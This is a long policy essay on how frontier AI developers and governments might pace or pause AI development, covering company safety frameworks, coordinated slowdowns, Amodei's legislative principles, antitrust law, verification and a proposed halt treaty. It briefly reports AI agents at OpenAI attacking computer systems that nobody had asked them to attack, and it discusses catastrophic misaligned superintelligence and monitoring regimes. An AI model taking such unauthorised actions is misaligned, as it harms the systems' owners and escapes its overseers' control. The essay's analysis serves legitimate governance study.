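By contrast, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards whatever the company's position in the race. OpenAI may relax them if another developer has built or released a system with similarly dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. It must first confirm this rigorously and conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

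If the two companies couldn't tell what their rivals have, OpenAI would therefore keep its safeguards in place, because it couldn't confirm that a rival was careless, while Anthropic wouldn't have to delay, because it couldn't show that it was ahead. OpenAI also needs more than a fear that a careless rival is catching up before it can relax its safeguards, whereas Anthropic's second version allowed it to act when a rival was only on track to pass a threshold.

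OpenAI's rule might not hold for long, however. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the frontier, and anyone who downloads one can remove many of its safeguards. Soon after OpenAI crossed a threshold, such a model could cross it too and trigger the exception. OpenAI could then easily meet the requirement to keep stronger protections than the other developer, which would have almost none. It would still have to show that relaxing its own safeguards added little to the danger, and this condition would probably restrain it most.

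Google DeepMind's wording is the loosest. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic drew much the same distinction a year later, with far more controversy. Google DeepMind didn't specify which developers mattered, what evidence it would need or how far it might lower its protections. In a near tie with a careless rival, OpenAI would have a test to apply and Anthropic would have to write a report, but Google DeepMind would have to decide without either requirement.

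### Can the promise ever apply?

Many people who followed Anthropic closely concluded in February that it had broken its word. Some also decided that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, as Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Williams and Freund also disliked the rewrite at first. They thought that without the pause commitment Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also thought a report admitting to high risk would attract less attention than a pause or a broken promise to pause. The loss of the commitment worried them less than it might have, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They became more positive as they studied the new policy. They particularly valued its risk reports and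 public list of safety goals, which they thought made the company more transparent.

Williams and Freund argue for the rewrite by comparing three choices. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would leave it unable to do frontier safety research. It could have kept the promise and then used the exception for rivals, which would have given it a reason to play down the additional risk from its models. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about the risks. They prefer the third choice because they think an honest account of a company's limits is better than a promise it won't keep.

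That is persuasive about the old promise, but Anthropic had other options. It could have kept a duty to pause with a narrower, testable exception, as OpenAI did, or promised a pause of fixed length, such as two months, whatever its rivals were doing. With either commitment, Anthropic could have been honest about competition and still been obliged to stop in some ordinary cases. Williams and Freund suggest some less demanding additions, including a minimum level of spending on the policy's safety goals and a requirement for board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. They also think it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to carry out even the plans it has committed to unilaterally.

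A more specific objection is that Appendix A's main promise may never apply. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close. Faster progress wouldn't help much. A company whose AI doubles its rate of progress may get a long way ahead in capability, but under Appendix A a lead depends on how soon a rival will have a highly capable model. If a rival is three months from having one, Anthropic's own advances don't lengthen that time.

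Anthropic replies that such promises become more useful as other developers do more to demonstrate their safety. If all the leading companies published convincing evidence of their safety, Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors would apply even in a close race. If the others made similar promises, each company would have a reason to show that it was careful, because the rest would then have to match it. A promise that covers a clear lead is also worth having, even if such a lead is unlikely. A company with nine months to spare could do more for safety than one with nine days, and investors would press it hard to use the extra time for something else.

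The objection is still mostly right about the present. Anthropic's main promise to delay applies only when it has the least to lose by delaying, and its promise for a close race depends on every serious competitor, including any Chinese one, choosing to be careful and open about it. No single company can make that happen, and until it happens, Anthropic's policy offers little protection. In a close race, whether Anthropic pauses depends mainly on its leaders' judgment, as it would without Appendix A.

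Anthropic may soon add to these rules. In an October 2026 roadmap, it wrote that policies against releasing dangerous models might need to be paired with measures on the speed of research. It plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Defining a "significant lead" in months in that framework would be useful, because outsiders could then check whether the promise applied.

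## Slow the leading companies together, behind the US lead over China

If one company pauses, its rivals can overtake it, and in a close race Anthropic's policy rarely requires it to take that risk. A different position became prominent in 2026. Its supporters accept that no single company can wait long without risking its lead, but they think the leading American companies could wait together, because their lead over their nearest Chinese rivals is larger than the gaps between them.

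According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article on Amodei's November essay, Amodei thinks that the American companies are usually at most a few months apart and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If "a few months" means two or three, the companies could at least double the time they have to spare by slowing down together.

### How an agreement changes the lead that matters

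A leader can lose its place only to a developer that keeps going. Call G the leader's gap, in months, over the nearest developer outside the agreement. The leader can delay for T months and stay ahead if

T < G.

Suppose again that Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI and six months ahead of the best Chinese developer, and that it is also three months ahead of Google. If Anthropic stops alone, it has two months before OpenAI catches up. If OpenAI agrees to stop as well, Anthropic has three months before Google catches up. If Google also joins, Anthropic has six months, the whole US lead over China. An agreement with Google but not OpenAI would gain Anthropic no time, because OpenAI would still catch up after two months.

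Only Anthropic has the full six months, though. The Chinese developer is three months behind Google, so if all three American companies stopped completely for six months, it would pass Google halfway through that period. Google, as the last of the three, would therefore have a reason to leave the agreement early, even while the United States was still ahead.

The companies could agree on a capability ceiling instead of a stop. If nobody may go beyond Anthropic's present level, OpenAI and Google can keep working until they reach it, while the Chinese developer still needs six months to get there. The United States keeps the same lead over China, but Anthropic loses its lead over its American competitors. The leading company should therefore prefer a common stop, while the companies behind it should prefer a common ceiling, so companies that all want to slow down may still struggle to agree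 on how.

Even the whole US lead over China may be too short for the extra year or two of alignment work that Amodei hopes for. The remaining time would have to come from slowing China down or from America's advantage in compute.

### The employees' statement

In July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published a short joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website lists 1,171 signatories, while IFP puts the number at more than 1,300. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google.

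The signatories say the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They think that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

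The statement calls for the means to slow down, including ways to check compliance, but doesn't commit anybody to slowing down, so people who disagree about when to do it could all sign. The effort would be international from the start, so it doesn't rely on the American lead. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

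### Amodei's three steps

In January 2026, Amodei thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. But on 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in a series of incidents, AI agents at OpenAI, and to a lesser extent at other companies, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Both are reasons to think that going fast is more dangerous than he had believed, but neither removes the obstacle he saw in January. His plan deals with that obstacle in three steps, which companies and governments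 need not take strictly in order.

The plan begins with *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who have employee-like access to a developer and check its safety practices and commitments. They would also report incidents and help assess the company's finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and has since begun working with evaluators. Amodei wanted governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

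Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The evaluators would check whether companies kept to the limits. This step would use the US lead over China. None of this is binding yet, and Amodei acknowledged that some of it would be legally difficult without government support.

The last step is for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei later applauded. A hotline could help both countries respond to an accident, but it wouldn't slow AI development in either country.

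Parekh writes that Altman, Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all supported the essay within hours. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, and officials in Washington called the idea a hoax. Kanchwala writes in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. Companies can agree that pacing doesn't mean stopping and still disagree about how much to slow down.

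### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An external auditor should assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

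None of these layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. A company could comply fully while moving at top speed, as long as it fixed the problems its auditors found.

The accord took effect as a voluntary promise and created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the accord leaves room for later laws and that Amodei described it to reporters as only "a start". Its main value for pacing is probably the regular meetings, which give the companies a government-approved forum where they could discuss stronger measures.

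### Five principles for a law

Amodei's essay of 30 November moved from coordination to legislation. It proposes five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as public release.
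- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Stanton (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei wants blocking decisions to follow a defined administrative process, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. The power to block internal use matters for pacing because a company that can't sell a model may still use it to build a better one.

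The waiting period is the most precise of the proposed limits. Suppose a new model makes research s times as fast as the previous model did, and the company has to wait w days before using it for capability research. During the wait its researchers carry on with the older model and do only w/s days' worth of work at the new speed. The wait therefore costs them

w × (1 − 1/s) days.

A 60-day wait delays the next model by 20 days if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and by 40 days if it makes research three times as fast. The limit therefore has little effect while AI helps research only modestly, and more effect as self-improvement speeds up, which is when Amodei most wants to slow development. But the delay can never be longer than the waiting period. A company might also avoid the rule by releasing improvements in small steps, none large enough to count as a "significantly"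 more capable model.

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to commercial pressure. If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait delays Anthropic's research by less than five days. Its safety and security teams may use the model during the wait, so they still get a two-week head start. Amodei said the wait could get longer, and Parekh reports that he calls such measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

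Pacing the frontier could work through capability thresholds. In Parekh's account, the government would block a company from training or deploying a more capable model unless its safety and security had improved to match. This rule sets no timetable, and it would greatly slow a company with weak safeguards but might not slow a well-prepared one at all.

To keep China from catching up during the slowdown, Amodei would tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He would also bar Chinese developers from using American data centres remotely and protect models better against theft and distillation. In the earlier condition, the domestic rules use up G, while the restrictions on China are meant to lengthen it. He doesn't make the slowdown conditional on a treaty. Some critics think he should, and others think the US shouldn't slow down at all.

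None of the five principles is federal law. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

### OpenAI's shared limits

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's. In November 2025, it had already asked whether the whole field should slow down as it got closer to recursive self-improvement. The Decoder reported that OpenAI later called for an international body that could slow AI development. In September 2026, OpenAI asked for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop".

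The November proposal, by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would have every frontier developer accept limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI presents this as a way to preserve human control while AI continues to improve. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

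OpenAI suggests measuring capability by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. For each word in a sample, take the probability p that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Then

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

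Perplexity has an advantage over ordinary test scores, because good models don't bunch up just below a maximum score. But a rule based on it would require companies to use the same text, keep it out of their training data and adjust for the different ways their models divide words into pieces. Later training can also make a model much better at programming or long tasks without improving its text prediction, so a model could become more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same.

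OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is closer to the actual danger, but developers would need to agree on a test for it. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. The proposal is not in force, even at OpenAI. It describes what a shared limit could look like, but leaves out most of what competitors would need to know to decide whether they could rely on one.

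### Competition law

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that by mid-September the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. He didn't expect the companies to need an antitrust exemption. But Amodei wanted the government to mediate the cooperation, or at least make it possible, for instance by issuing waivers. Yildirim (2026) reports both views in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*.

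The two men may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Lehane compared the talks to airlines sharing safety information, which they can do legally. Companies can also legally share information to defend against cyberattacks. Agreeing to limit the speed of development is legally much riskier. Felstead (2025) identifies three possible antitrust problems when AI companies cooperate: restricting output, dividing up markets and sharing information. A joint slowdown looks most like a restriction on output.

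American courts usually treat agreements between competitors to restrict output as illegal *per se*, which means the court doesn't weigh their possible benefits. Lawfare points out that a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. If a court saw it that way, the companies couldn't defend the pause by showing that it made AI safer. They would do better under the *rule of reason*, by which a court weighs an agreement's effects on competition, but the Supreme Court's ruling against the professional engineers would still count against them.

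The companies can't easily find out in advance whether antitrust law would let them slow down together. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies can still ask the agencies for an opinion, but Just Security warns that the answer often takes months. If the United States is six months ahead of China, much of that lead could be gone before the companies get an answer.

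In February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into collaborations of this kind. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, welcomed the inquiry and suggested asking whether a collaboration was likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A deliberate slowdown might well fail that test, because it would delay new products.

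Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July to give AI companies antitrust exemptions for safety cooperation. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that policymakers already have the tools to solve the antitrust problem. The officials who would use them have shown little enthusiasm. Attorney General Todd Blanche declined to prejudge the question. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because he thought the combination would protect them from new competitors.

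Some of those competitors agree. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) describes the request for an exemption as "a ruse", though it proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership. The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown would cut the companies' costs and protect their existing products, but the danger could still be real. A government could allow agreements about testing and the speed of training while still forbidding agreements about prices or customers.

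A law that set the pace directly would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making an agreement with one another. This is a strong practical reason for Amodei's move from coordination to legislation.

### Checking that everyone has slowed down

Inspectors can't tell whether a company has slowed down unless they know what to measure. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes three methods of pacing: limiting inputs such as compute, requiring companies to pass safety standards before they continue, and limiting how much progress they may make in a given time. Leicht thinks lasting pacing would need all three in sequence.

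Input limits are popular because outsiders can count chips, but Leicht thinks companies could game them fairly easily. For instance, a company told to shift chips from research to running its products could have its models write training material for their successors and call this ordinary use. Researchers could also keep inventing more efficient methods during the slowdown and apply them all when it ended, causing a jump in progress that would make up for some of the delay.

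Safety standards require a reliable test of safety and limits on progress require a reliable measure of capability, but neither exists yet for the most advanced systems. The evaluators' access is therefore very important, because someone inside the company can see what a training run is for, while an outside inspector may see only that the chips are in use.

They also have to detect violations quickly. If OpenAI were two months behind Anthropic and secretly kept working through an agreed stop, it would draw level after two months, so an inspection every three months could come too late. Detection has to take less time than the gap between the companies, which may be only weeks. Leicht worries about what could go wrong in 2027 between two quarterly reports, and thinks even embedded evaluators might not keep up if AI were rapidly building its own successors.

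### Companies that stay out or defect

If a company refuses to join, the others have no more time to spare than their lead over it. In the earlier example, if Google stayed out, Anthropic would have three months instead of six, and OpenAI would lose its place after one. A company far behind can stay out without doing much harm, so a voluntary group needs only the developers close to the front. But which developers it needs can change, because if members slow down for long enough, a company that seemed too weak to matter can become the nearest rival.

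If a company defects from a purely voluntary agreement, the others can accept being overtaken, or they can punish the defector by resuming at full speed, which restarts the race the agreement was meant to prevent. Apart from publicizing the defection, they have few other choices. Amodei argues for legislation because even if Anthropic and most other companies behaved perfectly safely, one defector would be enough to put the public at risk. A government with the powers he proposes could stop that company's training so that the others could continue the slowdown.

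American law can't require a Chinese company to slow down too. Export controls and better security may slow it, but if it still catches up, the American companies will have used up the whole US lead. Only an agreement between governments could then extend the slowdown without the US giving up first place.

### Should companies set their own pace?

Karpf thinks Amodei's September proposals sound good in the abstract but would leave too much to the industry. He believes Amodei is sincere but expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He argues that companies with this much money at stake shouldn't shape the system that regulates them.

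Karpf's most detailed objection is to embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can fine them heavily, whereas an evaluator invited by Anthropic has no such power. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn much less than the Anthropic employees they work beside, the good ones will apply for jobs there, and if the industry pays them well, they will depend on it. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop its client's fraud.

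Amodei answers much of this in his November essay. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants the law to require evaluators everywhere and let the government block dangerous models. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points.

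Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself was already too strong in September, when Amodei asked governments to impose embedded evaluators on every frontier company. But Karpf's suspicion about the details has some support, since critics of Anthropic's leaked draft bill say it was much weaker than Amodei's November principles, both on state law and on the government's power to block dangerous systems.

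Companies will have to help design any limit, because they know far more than regulators about how their models work. But someone else can choose the limit and employ the people who enforce it. Bank supervisors work for public agencies, and a law could make embedded evaluators public employees too, with salaries high enough to keep them.

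## Two cases against relying on a lead: too short, or too valuable to give up

According to Bauschard's summary, Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. Some AI safety researchers object that this lead is far too short for the work that has to be done in that time. The Trump administration and its supporters object that falling behind China is the greater danger, so the United States should keep all of its lead or extend it.

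### Years of work and months of lead

Lifland (2026) replied to Amodei for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* on 1 December, the day after Amodei proposed his five principles for a law. He called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that didn't go far enough. Amodei had written that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small", and had said little about international coordination. Lifland thinks that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is far shorter.

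He also estimated how much time Amodei's measures would gain. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improvement to a model, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept up its 14-day wait, it would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay that Amodei considered very substantial would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continued. These are medians from a very uncertain model, and Lifland thinks the last estimate is slightly too low. But even if the true effects were three times as large, the longest delay would be 15 months.

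Lifland would instead pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would fall back on its lead. American companies would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

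He names two deals worth seeking. One is Plan A, from the group's scenario *AI 2040*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe as a verified ban on runaway "intelligence explosions". Thomas Larsen says in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) that the plan would spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The other is a draft treaty that would stop the most advanced AI development.

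Lifland's argument depends most on the claim that safety work needs many years. He doesn't think a year or two is enough for researchers to learn how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, a lead somewhat longer than today's might provide most of that time.

### A careful leader with careless followers

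Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a more pessimistic version of the argument in 2022. He imagined a careful leader with careless competitors behind it. Once the leader could build an AI capable of destroying the world, he expected five others to gain the same ability within about two years. He argued that the leader would have to use that time to stop all of them, or its caution would only delay the catastrophe.

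Yudkowsky thought that no safe AI could stop other developers from building a dangerous one. An AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop anybody, and a careless follower would build something stronger a few months later. An AI strong enough to stop the others could kill everyone if it had the wrong goals. His example was a system that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. He didn't recommend this, but thought it showed roughly how much power the job would take. The leader would have to get such a system's goals right the first time, because nobody would survive to correct a serious mistake.

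On this view, researchers mainly lack knowledge. Yudkowsky guessed that people could build a safe superintelligence in perhaps six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Without the textbook, they would have to learn from many failures, as scientists usually do, and the most informative failures might be fatal.

Amodei gives a good reason to be less pessimistic. Researchers can now study many failures in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when aligning the available models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument, and expected many of the problems of superintelligence not to appear in weaker systems, or to come back after seeming to be fixed. The failures of 2026 should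 make researchers more hopeful than he was, because they show that some serious problems do appear early, but they can't show that all of them will.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the strongest developers could solve the problem by holding back together. Chips and algorithms would keep improving, so weaker groups could eventually build the systems the leaders had chosen not to build. Only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both would remove the time limit.

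### A treaty to stop

Scher, Abecassis and two other MIRI researchers have since drafted a treaty that would halt progress in algorithms and tightly control the use of chips. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Under the treaty, the two countries would therefore lead a coalition to enforce the halt worldwide.

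The treaty bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need no permission. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could train another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing models.

To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A cluster of that size would need to run continuously for roughly two to four years to reach the upper limit.

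Limits on computing power would not last by themselves, because better algorithms reduce the amount that developers need. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. After n years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take

10²⁴ / 3ⁿ FLOP.

This falls below 10²² after just over four years, and a developer could then train the same model without seeking approval. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable, with exceptions for particular uses such as self-driving cars.

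If a country openly broke the rules or stayed outside the treaty, members would start with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and could then take stronger measures to disrupt its project. The halt might last for decades, until alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and broadly agreed on which methods work. Scher and colleagues think a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead.

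### Could inspectors check it?

Large training runs would be the easiest to inspect, because they need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that come from a small number of suppliers. Inspectors would have to visit the chips in person at first, because remote monitoring technology is still immature. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten ways to detect violations and gives an example of how a country might evade each one. The chips that countries already own are a particular problem, since China and the United States would each suspect the other of hiding some.

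Research would be much harder to police. Scher and colleagues plan to rely on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews, which they consider feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the research. This argument is less reassuring now than when they published the draft in November 2025. If AI systems do much of the research, a secret project needs fewer people, which leaves inspectors fewer to interview.

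The draft warns that AI able to automate its own development could find algorithms that make up for limits on hardware. This is one reason its drafters want to stop before anyone builds such a system. They thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. Since then, Anthropic has said that it has met its own threshold for automated AI research, so the treaty would probably need more intrusive inspections today.

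A slowdown like Plan A would be harder to check than a halt in one respect. Inspectors would have to judge how fast research was going, whereas under a halt they could treat any large training run as a violation.

### Would the United States and China agree to it?

The two governments have at least started talking. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). The incident hotline followed in September. Both measures deal with dangers the countries share, and neither would require them to give up any capability.

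The reaction to Amodei's September essay was discouraging. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Chinese state media called the proposal an American strategy of containment, while European governments said that halting AI was not an option. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik International, presented Chinese experts who thought Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to hold China back. This coverage does not establish Beijing's negotiating position, but it shows how easily a proposal from the leader looks like an attempt to stay ahead. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position that *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted even with the attitude of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

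Governments would struggle to agree on terms even if they feared the technology equally. China, like the American companies trailing Anthropic, would prefer a common ceiling to a common stop, while American officials would prefer the stop.

In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls it "complete BS" that China would refuse to slow down and then win. Amodei used to be much closer to the view Graylin rejects. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead "absolutely correct" and expected both countries to keep going unless there was very strong evidence of danger. Incidents have since changed his mind, but they haven't yet persuaded either government to accept a limit on its capabilities, so a treaty looks possible but not close.

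### Pausing before there is a deal

Lifland's plan is most vulnerable during the negotiations. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union took two and a half years. If American companies stopped throughout a negotiation that long, they would lose a lead of six to twelve months well before it ended.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, worries about people who support pausing without any plan for what happens if the race continues. In *Against SURA* (2026; the initials stand for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), he too prefers a global pause, ideally lasting decades. But he wants to keep a fallback in which the careful companies stop together for as long as their joint lead allows and use the time for alignment research. They would stop at the last possible moment, when they had systems on the brink of superintelligence to work with,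 so a company that had already dropped out of the race couldn't take part.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a sensible pause would be limited or conditional. A company would stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody followed. Lifland's proposal is similar, since it allows American companies to resume. But Irving points out that companies aren't good at acting on ambiguous evidence about what others will do, and Lifland's plan requires somebody to judge from such evidence, within months, whether China is determined to race.

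A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose the United States has a six-month lead, pauses for three months to seek a deal, and would gain ten years from a successful one. If the talks fail, the pause has cost three months. It is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a deal by more than

3 / 120 = 2.5%.

Greenblatt and Larsen's reasoning suggests that a month just before superintelligence could be worth four earlier ones. In that case, the three lost months count as twelve, and the pause has to raise the chance by 10 percentage points. So a short pause with a deadline could be a good bet if it had a real effect on China. Alexander objects to giving up the fallback for an "infinitesimal" improvement in the odds, and he would be right about a pause that China ignored.

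### Keeping ahead of China

The Trump administration believes the lead keeps the country safe. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters "Whoever wins AI, wins" the day after Amodei's September essay. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he accepted that some rules might be needed but thought that winning would itself help with the risks.

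Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been more explicit about the danger. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026: *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026).

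Its supporters add that slowing down would help China without making AI much safer. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, warned in June that too much regulation could erase a US lead of only six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). When Amodei proposed a slowdown, Sacks replied that a company frightened by its own models was free to hold them back and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

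Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan would hurt both efforts. Checks before release and the power to withdraw a model don't suit open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. He says that China already leads in these models and that users downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months.

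The administration will apparently accept a short delay for a specific danger, but not a general slowdown for dangers it considers unlikely. Garekar recalls that in June it banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

### Widening a lead in order to spend it

Anthropic agrees with the administration about China but draws a different conclusion. In July 2026 its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, estimated the US lead at six to nine months. He said it could have been "a year to 18 months" if Chinese companies had not distilled American models. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company wanted tighter export controls and was shutting down millions of accounts a week to stop the distillation.

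Two months later Amodei asked the same industry to slow down. The two requests are compatible, because the extra year of alignment work he wants would fit within the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic said it hoped to secure in its May paper on 2028. Anthropic also argues in the paper that such a lead would improve the chances of cooperating with China on safety, according to HODL FM, a news site. Bessent similarly said in May that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead.

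Cutting off distillation could immediately lengthen the lead by slowing the Chinese developers, without any American company moving faster. But accounts are easy to replace, and the need to close millions of them every week suggests that the developers keep regaining access.

The administration could also adopt every measure Anthropic wants against China but reject the slowdown. The race would then last longer, and AI development would continue at the same speed. Amodei's plan therefore depends on a government that currently supports acting against China but not slowing down.

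### Does a lead in models bring lasting power?

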